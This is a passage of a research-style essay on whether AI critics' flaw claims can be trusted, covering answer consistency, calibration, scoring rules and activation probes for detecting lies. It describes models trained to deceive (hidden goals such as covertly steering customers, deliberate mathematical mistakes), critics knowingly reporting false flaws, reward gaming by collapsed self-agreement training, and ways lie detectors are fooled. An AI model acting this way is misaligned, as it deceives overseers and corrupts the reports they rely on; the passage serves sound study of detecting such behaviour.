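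Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14%. Agreement between answers remained a good guide to correctness on the mathematics problems, but it can be much less reliable on harder questions. Althoubi cites work by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, although the data came from students' separate runs and lacked the exact model versions.

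Consistency alone is also a poor basis for choosing a critic. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, after accounting for benchmark scores, models that applied medical concepts more consistently were also more prone to known medical mistakes. This link held across models, but a single model's consistency on a concept did not predict whether it would make mistakes about that concept.

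### Why repetition is weak evidence

A changing answer can therefore be good evidence against a claim even when a stable answer is only weak evidence for it. Suppose that of 1,000 flaw claims, 300 are real, 400 are guesses, and 300 are sincere errors or deliberate falsehoods. Each time the question is rephrased, the critic repeats the same 90% of the real flaws, 10% of the guesses, and 95% of the errors and falsehoods.

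The critic then repeats 595 claims, of which 270 are real, so repetition raises the probability that a claim is real from 30% to 45%. Of the 405 claims that change, only 30 are real, so a change lowers the probability to 7%. Asking more times would filter out more of the guesses, but none of the sincere errors that the critic always repeats.

This assumes that critics reliably repeat real flaws, but they may notice a subtle one only occasionally. Dong measured this with 110 Python functions that passed the tests shown to the reviewing model but failed hidden ones. The model flagged 10.7% of them in an average reading and 30.0% at least once in eight readings. These figures imply that it flagged the functions in this 30% in fewer than three of the eight readings on average. It also flagged 16.0% of 150 correct functions at least once.

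Ignoring every claim that appeared in fewer than half of the readings would probably have discarded many useful warnings, although some of the flags may have named the wrong fault. The same model was more consistent on the scientific programs, with instructions focused on the step. Among the programs it flagged at least once, it flagged the faulty ones in about 85% of readings and the correct ones in about 55%. How often a critic repeats a real flaw therefore depends on the kind of work.

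The next table changes only one assumption in the example above, the share of real flaws that the critic repeats every time.

| Real flaws that the critic repeats | Chance that a repeated claim is real | Chance that a changing claim is real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 7% |
| 50% | 32% | 29% |
| 30% | 22% | 36% |

If the critic repeats half of the real flaws, repetition provides almost no information. If it repeats only 30%, a claim that changes between phrasings is more likely to be real than one that stays the same. A team without labels would not know which row applied to subtle flaws like the one in step 212, which may be the flaws people most need critics to find.

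Pooling reports from several readings keeps the subtle flaws. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that the same model identified different defects in different reviews of the same code, and that using a model to combine several reviews improved the balance between finding defects and avoiding false reports. But more readings also produce more flags on correct code, as Dong's results show. Repetition alone can't both filter out guesses and keep flaws that are hard to notice, so a team has to choose between the two.

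### Training a critic to agree with itself

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models to be more consistent, because some failures appear only when someone compares several answers. In sycophancy, for example, a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion, though each answer may look reasonable on its own. They propose scoring each pair of answers 0 if the two are consistent and −1 if they are not, and training the model to raise the average score. A developer could penalize a critic for changing its verdict on step 212 when the user claims to trust the argument.

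Consistency training could make critics less sensitive to framing, but a critic that always reported a false assumption would also get a perfect consistency score. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that models can satisfy a consistency rule with unhelpful answers, and recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training on correct or helpful answers. They also cite Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can make models built to study sycophancy more sycophantic. Improvement on one consistency test may not carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large inconsistencies between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of questions, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

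The risk is clearest when a model is rewarded only for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times, then rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. This worked well at first. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems was about equal to that of a model trained with the correct answers.

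With the third set, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement suddenly rose. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, but they recommend deciding when to stop by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers.

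This kind of training can't correct a mistake. Suppose a critic reports the flaw in step 212 in 50% of its answers, finds no flaw in 30%, and names a different flaw in 20%. If the reward for an answer is the chance that another answer matches it, the rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. Only the first answer has an above-average reward, so training makes it more common, whether or not the flaw exists.

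Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyzed this process mathematically. In their analysis, a model without enough encouragement to explore other answers almost always settles on the answer that was most common at the start. Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it preserves the answers' ranking by frequency, so it cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. In an experiment on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it made a single answer less accurate.

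*Co-rewarding* (2025) reduces the risk of collapse by drawing some of the supervision from a second view of the data, so the model's current answers no longer determine their own reward. This makes it harder to earn a reward with one fixed answer. But it would not correct a critic that misread the definition behind step 212 in both views.

Training a critic to agree with itself also undermines the tests that depend on variation. If its guesses about step 212 varied before training, that variation would have shown some uncertainty. After training, it might give one of those guesses every time, and repeated sampling could no longer distinguish the guess from a sincere belief.

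## Does a critic's stated confidence separate real flaws from invented ones?

A team can ask a critic how sure it is instead of inferring its uncertainty from how much its answers vary. The critic might report that step 212 relies on a false assumption and add that it is 80% sure. But that number is also a claim made by the critic. A critic that has misread a definition may be confident in its mistake, and one that knowingly reports a false flaw can also overstate its confidence.

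### A calibrated critic can be uninformative

A critic is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are real. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 flaw claims are real, and that a critic gives every claim 30% confidence. This critic is perfectly calibrated, but its answers contain no information about which 300 are real. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank real flaws above invented ones.

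The table compares this critic with two others that judge the same claims. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of flaws that are real, measured within groups of claims with similar confidence and weighted by group size. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one real and one invented flaw, in which the critic gives the real flaw higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

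| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every claim | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 200 claims (180 real), 15% for the other 800 (120 real) | 0 | 0.79 |
| 99% for every real flaw, 98% for every invented one | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The critic in the second row states 90% confidence in three-fifths of the real flaws but in only 3% of the invented ones, so a stated 90% has a likelihood ratio of 21. The critic in the third row states near-certainty about every claim, but a team could still separate the real flaws from the invented ones perfectly if it knew to set the cutoff between 98% and 99%. To find that cutoff, the team would need some claims that somebody had checked.

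Low calibration error can be a misleading sign of quality. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to prove 398 theorems from recent research in theoretical computer science. Each model stated its confidence while writing a proof, and three AI judges then voted on whether to accept it. The judges accepted 2.0% of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.8 at "high" effort, or about eight, but its calibration error was 1.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort had 10.8% accepted and an error of 19.1 points.

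The three settings of Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration errors and the lowest acceptance rates of the eight configurations tested. A model that gave every proof a 2% chance would have had an even lower calibration error. Yang and colleagues note that Opus 4.8's low error is consistent with confidence that stays near a low acceptance rate, and does not show that the model can identify its rare accepted proofs.

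### Where the truth enters the score

To reward a critic for honest confidence, a developer needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a critic that states the probability it actually assigns to a claim. A common one is the Brier score:

penalty = (*a* − *q*)²

Here *q* is the stated confidence, and *a* is 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it is invented. Suppose a critic states 80% confidence in each of two flaws, one real and one invented. The penalty is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, for the real flaw and (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64, for the invented one.

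If a claim has a probability *p* of being real, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The critic cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For a claim with a 30% chance of being real, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the critic says 30% and 0.46 if it says 80%. The average penalty over many claims also depends on discrimination. The three critics in the table would have average penalties of 0.21, 0.12 and 0.67, so the informative, calibrated critic does best.

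Calculating any of these penalties requires *a*, which the team doesn't know for the claim about step 212. If the team uses the specialists' majority opinion instead, the rule will reward the critic for predicting that opinion. If it uses another critic's verdict, this is a form of peer prediction, like Miller and colleagues' scheme for product reviews. A proper scoring rule gives a critic a reason to be honest about whatever outcome the developer can observe, so it cannot replace verification.

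### What models know about their own answers

Early results suggested that language models can usefully estimate their own reliability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included the lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. Critics may have the same problem, because "there is no flaw" is a similar kind of answer.

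For open-ended questions, a model proposed an answer and then assigned a probability to that answer being true. These probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones and were well calibrated when the model first saw examples of the task. Without examples, calibration was worse, partly because models tend to find their own answers plausible. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. Showing the model several of its other attempts before it judged one also helped.

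Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of tasks but were poorly calibrated there. Any signal that a team tests on checkable flaws could have the same problem when applied to flaws that can't be checked.

Most of these experiments used base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, although rescaling their probabilities with a single number largely fixed this on several tests. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found the same pattern in three newer model families, where each base model was better calibrated on trivia questions than the version trained further. For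 one family, Olmo2, they tested the model after each stage of further training, and every type had made its calibration worse.

### Why a critic gains by guessing

Part of the explanation may be how developers grade models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know and about 64 if it guesses, although guessing also produces about 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues compare this guessing to students' bluffing in exams, and note that bluffs tend to be specific and overconfident.

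The same argument applies to critics. If a critic earns one point for each real flaw and loses nothing for an invented one, reporting a flaw that has a 5% chance of being real earns 0.05 points on average. Staying silent earns none, so the critic maximizes its reward by reporting everything it can think of. The bonus for flagged passages had a similar effect on CriticGPT's critiques.

A penalty for invented flaws can fix this if someone can recognize them. If a critic loses 7/3 of a point for an invented flaw, it gains by reporting a claim only when the claim's chance of being real is above 70%. But if raters recognize only half of the invented flaws and reward the rest as real, the critic gains by reporting any claim with more than a 40% chance of being real. If they recognize only 30%, the threshold falls to zero and the penalty no longer discourages guessing. On work like the argument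 containing step 212, raters might recognize even fewer.

Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, because adding a few hallucination tests won't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They also argue that the errors originate in pretraining rather than in grading. A base model produces false statements even if all its training data is true, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Under their assumptions, a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misclassify statements from an equal mix of valid statements and random errors.

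"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a lower bound on errors for facts with no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof relies on base models being well calibrated in a technical sense, so good calibration doesn't prevent a model from inventing facts. By the same reasoning, a critic that cannot tell whether independence fails in step 212 cannot reliably avoid claiming that it fails when it holds.

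### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is now 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 80%, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. At 10%, a wrong answer loses only 0.01. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model says so, the expected reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

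Both parts of the reward are necessary. A model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. A critic trained that way could fill its report with absurd flaws, each marked 0%. The combined reward would still encourage a critic to include guesses, since *p*² is never negative and leaving a guess out scores zero, but it would also encourage the critic to label them as guesses.

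The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table shows the results on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets. "Answer probability" is the average probability that the ordinarily trained model gave to the words of its answer.

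| Source of confidence | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, calibration error | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated reward, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. The calibrated reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. But the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 69% of the time. Answer probability ranked answers slightly better on HotpotQA, even though its calibration error was twelve times as large.

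The model also remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. Consistency tests like those of Fluri and colleagues could reveal the same problem in a critic.

Damani and colleagues needed the correct answer to every training question. A developer could train critics the same way on planted bugs or settled reports, and a critic could then give a confidence for the claim about step 212 without anyone checking it. But that confidence is useful only if critics are as well calibrated on flaws that nobody can check as on the flaws they were trained on.

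### Calibration without labels

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid using any labels. Two of them use the base model as a reference because it is often better calibrated than the model developers make from it.

BaseCal gives the later model's answer to the base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to each word or word fragment as the confidence. A second version, which needs less computation, learns to estimate this confidence from the later model's internal activity. Tan and colleagues tested both versions on five sets of factual questions with three model families. The full version reduced calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best alternatives that use no labels. For one Llama model, calibration error on trivia questions was 0.17 with the model's own word probabilities and 0.03 with BaseCal. On SQuAD, another set of factual questions,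 BaseCal only reduced the error from 0.53 to 0.30, while an adjustment fitted with labels achieved 0.09.

BaseCal relies on the base model being calibrated about the answers it scores. This is plausible for trivia, where the training text may contain the right answer many times, but no such text records whether step 212 is sound. The average word probability of a short factual answer also mostly reflects how plausible the answer is, whereas that of a long critique depends on how conventional its wording is as well. Objections about unstated independence assumptions are common, so a base model might assign one a high probability whether or not it is true.

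Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the equivalent assumption explicitly in *Calibration without Ground Truth*. They assume that a weaker reference model is calibrated and use it to correct a strong model whose confidence may be wrong. Their method makes the smallest change to the strong model's probabilities that removes the contradictions between the two models.

In the paper's example, adapted here to flaw claims, a reference gives every claim a 50% chance of being real. The strong model gives half of the claims 10% and the other half 70%, for an average of 40%. If the reference is calibrated, half of the claims are real, so the strong model's average is too low. The smallest correction, measured by Brier score, raises the 10% to 20% and the 70% to 80%.

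If half of the claims are real, this correction reduces the average Brier penalty by 0.01, regardless of which ones are real. This holds even if the strong model ranks the two groups backwards, so that 90% of the claims it gives lower confidence are real and only 10% of those it gives higher confidence are. The correction fixes the average confidence but not the ranking. If the reference is wrong and only 30% of the claims are real, the same correction increases the penalty by 0.03.

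With base models as the references, the method reduced calibration error by more than 40% across three families of 8-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests. Kong and colleagues also show how the guarantee weakens when the reference is imperfect, and suggest that prior knowledge or a small set of labels could help in choosing the reference. A team that can't check the flaws faces much the same problem in choosing a calibrated reference as in finding a calibrated critic.

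Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) describe a third method, BASC, in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They ask a model each training question twice and record only whether the answers match. A single match or mismatch is weak evidence about how consistently the model answers that question, but results pooled over many questions are informative. One version of BASC trains a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal activity, then adjusts the predictions to fit the observed rates of agreement. Another adjusts the model's word probabilities directly, without a classifier. After training, BASC needs only one answer to each new question.

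The researchers tested nine reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems and six of those models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over all 36 combinations.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Word probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| BASC applied to word probabilities | 0.069 | 0.647 |
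| BASC with a classifier (five answers per question) | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| The same procedure trained with correct answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |

BASC removed about two-thirds of the calibration error in word probabilities but did not improve how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. The classifier did improve the ranking, but much less than sampling 100 answers to every question did.

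BASC's mathematical guarantee covers only how well the confidence matches the model's consistency. The remaining error depends on the difference between the model's consistency and its accuracy, which nobody can measure without labels. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that BASC inherits the mistakes of a consistently wrong model, which repeated sampling also misses. If a critic misreads the definition behind step 212 in 95 of 100 answers, a confidence of 95% would be badly misleading about the flaw even though it matches the critic's consistency.

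### How confident are critics in their own advice?

Most of this evidence concerns models answering questions, and much less concerns critics. *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) paired GPT-4 and GPT-5, which wrote programs for coding contests, with three critics. When an online judge rejected a program, a critic diagnosed the failure and suggested a repair. The critic also rated its confidence that the next attempt would pass on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to 20–100%.

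On 200 problems, only 4.6–9.6% of the hints led directly to an accepted program, depending on the pairing, and the critics' calibration errors ranged from 0.37 to 0.53. Some of this error came from the scale, because the lowest rating meant 20% confidence. But a critic that always chose that rating would have had an error of only 0.10–0.15, so most of the error came from critics choosing higher ratings.

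Still, the hints that critics rated with the highest confidence were followed by success 30–58% of the time, far above the average. The critics were therefore badly calibrated but could partly distinguish promising hints from poor ones, whereas Opus 4.8's low calibration error on TCSAlgBench was no evidence of that ability. A team with past results could correct the critics' ratings by replacing each one with the success rate previously observed at that rating. Tabassum and colleagues suggest preferring the better-calibrated critics and ignoring hints with low confidence.

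These ratings only approximate a critic's confidence that a flaw is real. The next attempt could fail even after a correct diagnosis, because the programmer model botched the repair or the program had a second bug, and it could succeed despite a wrong diagnosis. The critics also saw only programs that the judge had already rejected, so the experiment could not test how confident they would be about flaws they claimed to find in sound programs.

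## Can internal activity show whether a critic believes its own claim?

A critic that lies about a flaw can also lie about its confidence, but its internal activity may still differ from that of a critic that believes what it writes. A model's developer can record this activity, as can anyone who runs a model with public weights, but a team that uses a critic through a company's website usually can't.

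### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them in large models. The activations encode what the model has computed so far and will use to choose its next words, possibly including whether a statement is true.

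A linear probe is a formula that turns one such list into a score. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

A standard function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), converts the score *s* into a probability. For example, with only three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, respective weights of 1, 0.5 and −2, and a constant of 0.3, the score is 0.8 and the probability is 69%.

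Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to find the weights of a probe that detects lying. They start with about 200 simple facts. For each one, they tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and either way insert the same words as its reply, such as "The blue whale is the". They average one layer's activations over the reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot learn whether the finished sentence is true. A fitting procedure then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's score predicts as well as possible which instruction the model received.

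A probe trained this way learns whatever separates the two sets of recordings, which may not be lying in general. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. With the standard instructions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on lies that a prompt openly requested. On lies that a model told under pressure about facts it knew, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised this to 0.697, but the researchers found the best instructions by trying many on lies they had already labeled. A team probing a critic would have to know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

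### What would a perfect reading deliver?

A probe that always showed whether a critic believed its own flaw claim would catch every claim the critic knew was false, but it would miss sincere errors. It might also expose guesses, since a critic that has not decided whether a step is sound should show neither belief nor disbelief, unless arguing for the flaw has convinced it.

How much this would help depends on why the critic invents flaws. In the table, 300 of 1,000 flaw claims are real, and the critic believes all 300. Each row divides the 700 invented flaws differently.

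| Sincere errors | Guesses | Knowing falsehoods | Chance that a passed claim is real, if guesses fail | Chance if guesses pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 100 | 60% | 33% |
| 600 | 50 | 50 | 33% | 32% |
| 50 | 50 | 600 | 86% | 75% |

For the mostly sincere critic in the second row, a perfect probe would raise the probability that a flaw is real from 30% to only 33%.

A critic's belief is also evidence of a flaw only if the critic believes in real flaws more often than in unreal ones. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT-6 Astra rejected correct and incorrect code at nearly the same rate. If it believed its verdicts, a probe that detected belief perfectly would have passed all of those rejections, including the rejections of correct code.

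### Looking for truth without labels

A probe might be more useful if it could find what a model knows, regardless of what the model writes. Training such a probe normally requires statements that people have labeled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern in the activations that gives the two opposite scores.

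The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether two sources of error are independent. For each question, the researchers write one version of the text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" recordings from each "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply learn which word comes last. They then search for weights that give the two versions probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, with the smallest total penalty:

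penalty = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term is added, which is smaller when one of the two versions has a probability near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25.

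Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. They then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the models to keep giving wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of its probe did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). A team would hope for a similar result with a lying critic, whose activations would still carry the right answer when its output was false.

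The penalty doesn't show which of the probe's two answers means "true", because swapping the answers leaves the penalty unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which required knowing the correct answers, but they also describe a way to choose without labels in principle. The verdicts of three critics are ambiguous in the same way when nobody has an answer key.

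A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the condition perfectly. For example, a probe could track whether a claim mentions an unstated assumption. It would give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 if the claim mentions one, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero, even though the probe ignores whether the claim is true.

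The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the researchers also tested whether the search finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether movie reviews were positive. The probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead predicted perfectly which word the prompt contained. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. When the prompt described only Alice's general views, almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion on the topic those views concerned. The activations still contained information about the reviews, but it was less prominent.

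*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that contrast-consistent search uses subtraction to remove the most prominent difference between the two versions, then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. A critic's prompt may contain the opinions of specialists or earlier reviewers, and a critic trained on human ratings may also represent what a rater would find convincing. A probe trained without labels might pick up any of these instead, and the team would have no answer key to catch the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods without labels to have similar trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

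### Prompted and trained liars

Labels can solve this problem only if they describe what the model believes, so researchers need models that demonstrably believe the opposite of what they write. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held such beliefs. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might say it by reflex, with no belief either way. Similarly, a critic that reports an independence assumption by reflex would be guessing rather than lying.

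Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute first tested 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They prompted the models to lie in answering trivia questions that the models got right under a neutral prompt. They then trained 13 models to hide something, starting from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind, for example, assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender.

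To check that the models held the hidden beliefs, the researchers discarded an answer if the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, if a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about themselves, a model that believed the user was a woman should have chosen feminine forms. In such tests, one Qwen version acted on its belief about the user's gender in 60% of cases, and the other did in 78%.

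The researchers compared three detectors that do not read the reasoning. The Apollo probe follows a recipe much like the one above. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. For the third detector, they ask 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and look for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives medians.

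| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but it still ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time. Part of its failure therefore came from a badly placed cutoff, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers to everyday instructions. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were also close to chance when the researchers prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to lie, while the Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85.

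Cutoffs also distorted an earlier result. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the original Apollo probe detected at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the cutoff using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classified whole answers by their average score. With the cutoff corrected, the probe detected 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing test.

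A fourth detector, a language model that read the trained liars' reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favored it because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning gave away. They acknowledge that the problem is more general. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection, so testers can only use lies that some method has already exposed. Such tests can never include a critic whose lies leave no recognizable trace. Measured accuracy may therefore overstate how well detectors catch the lies that matter most, and the researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

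### The same denial, true and false

Four months later, a different group (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. About three-quarters were existing exchanges to which they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Most of the rest came from models that lied in games, on instruction or under pressure. The false statements contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without studying each model's beliefs.

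They call a statement a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false, and they count any of three things as enough to show belief:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for the belief;
- the model states the belief once the researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise;
- the model did well in training that it could not have mastered without absorbing the belief.

The first criterion works for simple facts but not for step 212. Suppose the definition a hundred pages earlier clearly made the two sources of error independent. A critic that misread it would still count as believing they were independent, so its sincere error would count as a lie. The second criterion is more promising, because a team could ask the critic about the two sources of error without mentioning flaws. Hollinsworth and colleagues also point out that a claim can be true even if the speaker believes it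 is false. For example, a critic that wrongly thinks step 212 is sound could invent an objection that turns out to be right.

In one test, the researchers trained a model to steer business customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and to deny doing so. A second model truthfully denied having the same goal. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the conversations had the same structure and the text could not reveal which denial was the lie. Their probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

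The researchers could also compare lies with true denials from the same model. The Bird Labs model pursued its goal only when a line in the prompt identified the user as a business customer, and behaved normally toward free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, at a cutoff that flagged 2% of its honest answers to business customers. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that may believe it has no hidden goal. Similarly, a critic told to act as a harsh reviewer might believe that step 212 is flawed while playing that role, but believe the step is sound when asked to defend the argument.

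Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had less success distinguishing lies from honest denials when the wording was identical. They studied models that answered "I do not know the answer" to hazardous questions, which is a lie only if the model does know. They added the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody can answer, and recorded the activations. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question distinguished lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth.

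They also showed how easily a lie detector can seem to work. In one test set, nearly all the lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Probes built from honest and deceptive role-play mainly tracked this wording. If invented flaw claims tend to use certain phrases, a probe could likewise look accurate on critics by tracking those phrases.

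### Why did the two results differ?

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven kinds of trained liar that Cooney and colleagues created. The table gives the AUROC for each group. The first group includes models that invent citations or subtly promote themselves.

| What the models hide | Did-You-Lie probe | Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|
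| Four kinds of biased or misleading behavior | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
| An assumption about the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Deliberate mistakes in mathematics | about 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The gap is smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because Cooney and colleagues emphasized balanced accuracy at a fixed cutoff, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasized AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. Part of the remaining gap comes from probe design, since the Did-You-Lie probe reads one layer at one token and the newer probe reads six layers across the whole last exchange. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple one-layer probes on their own data, the median AUROC at the deeper layers was 0.74 to 0.86.

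The probe's design therefore accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. The other differences, including the larger and more varied training data, account for at most about 0.11. The researchers did not separate the effect of the data from the effects of the honest answers used for comparison, the questions asked or the Qwen version. In this comparison, their probe also had access to the models' reasoning, which stated the hidden goals. With the reasoning removed and the Bird Labs model included, the median was still 0.91.

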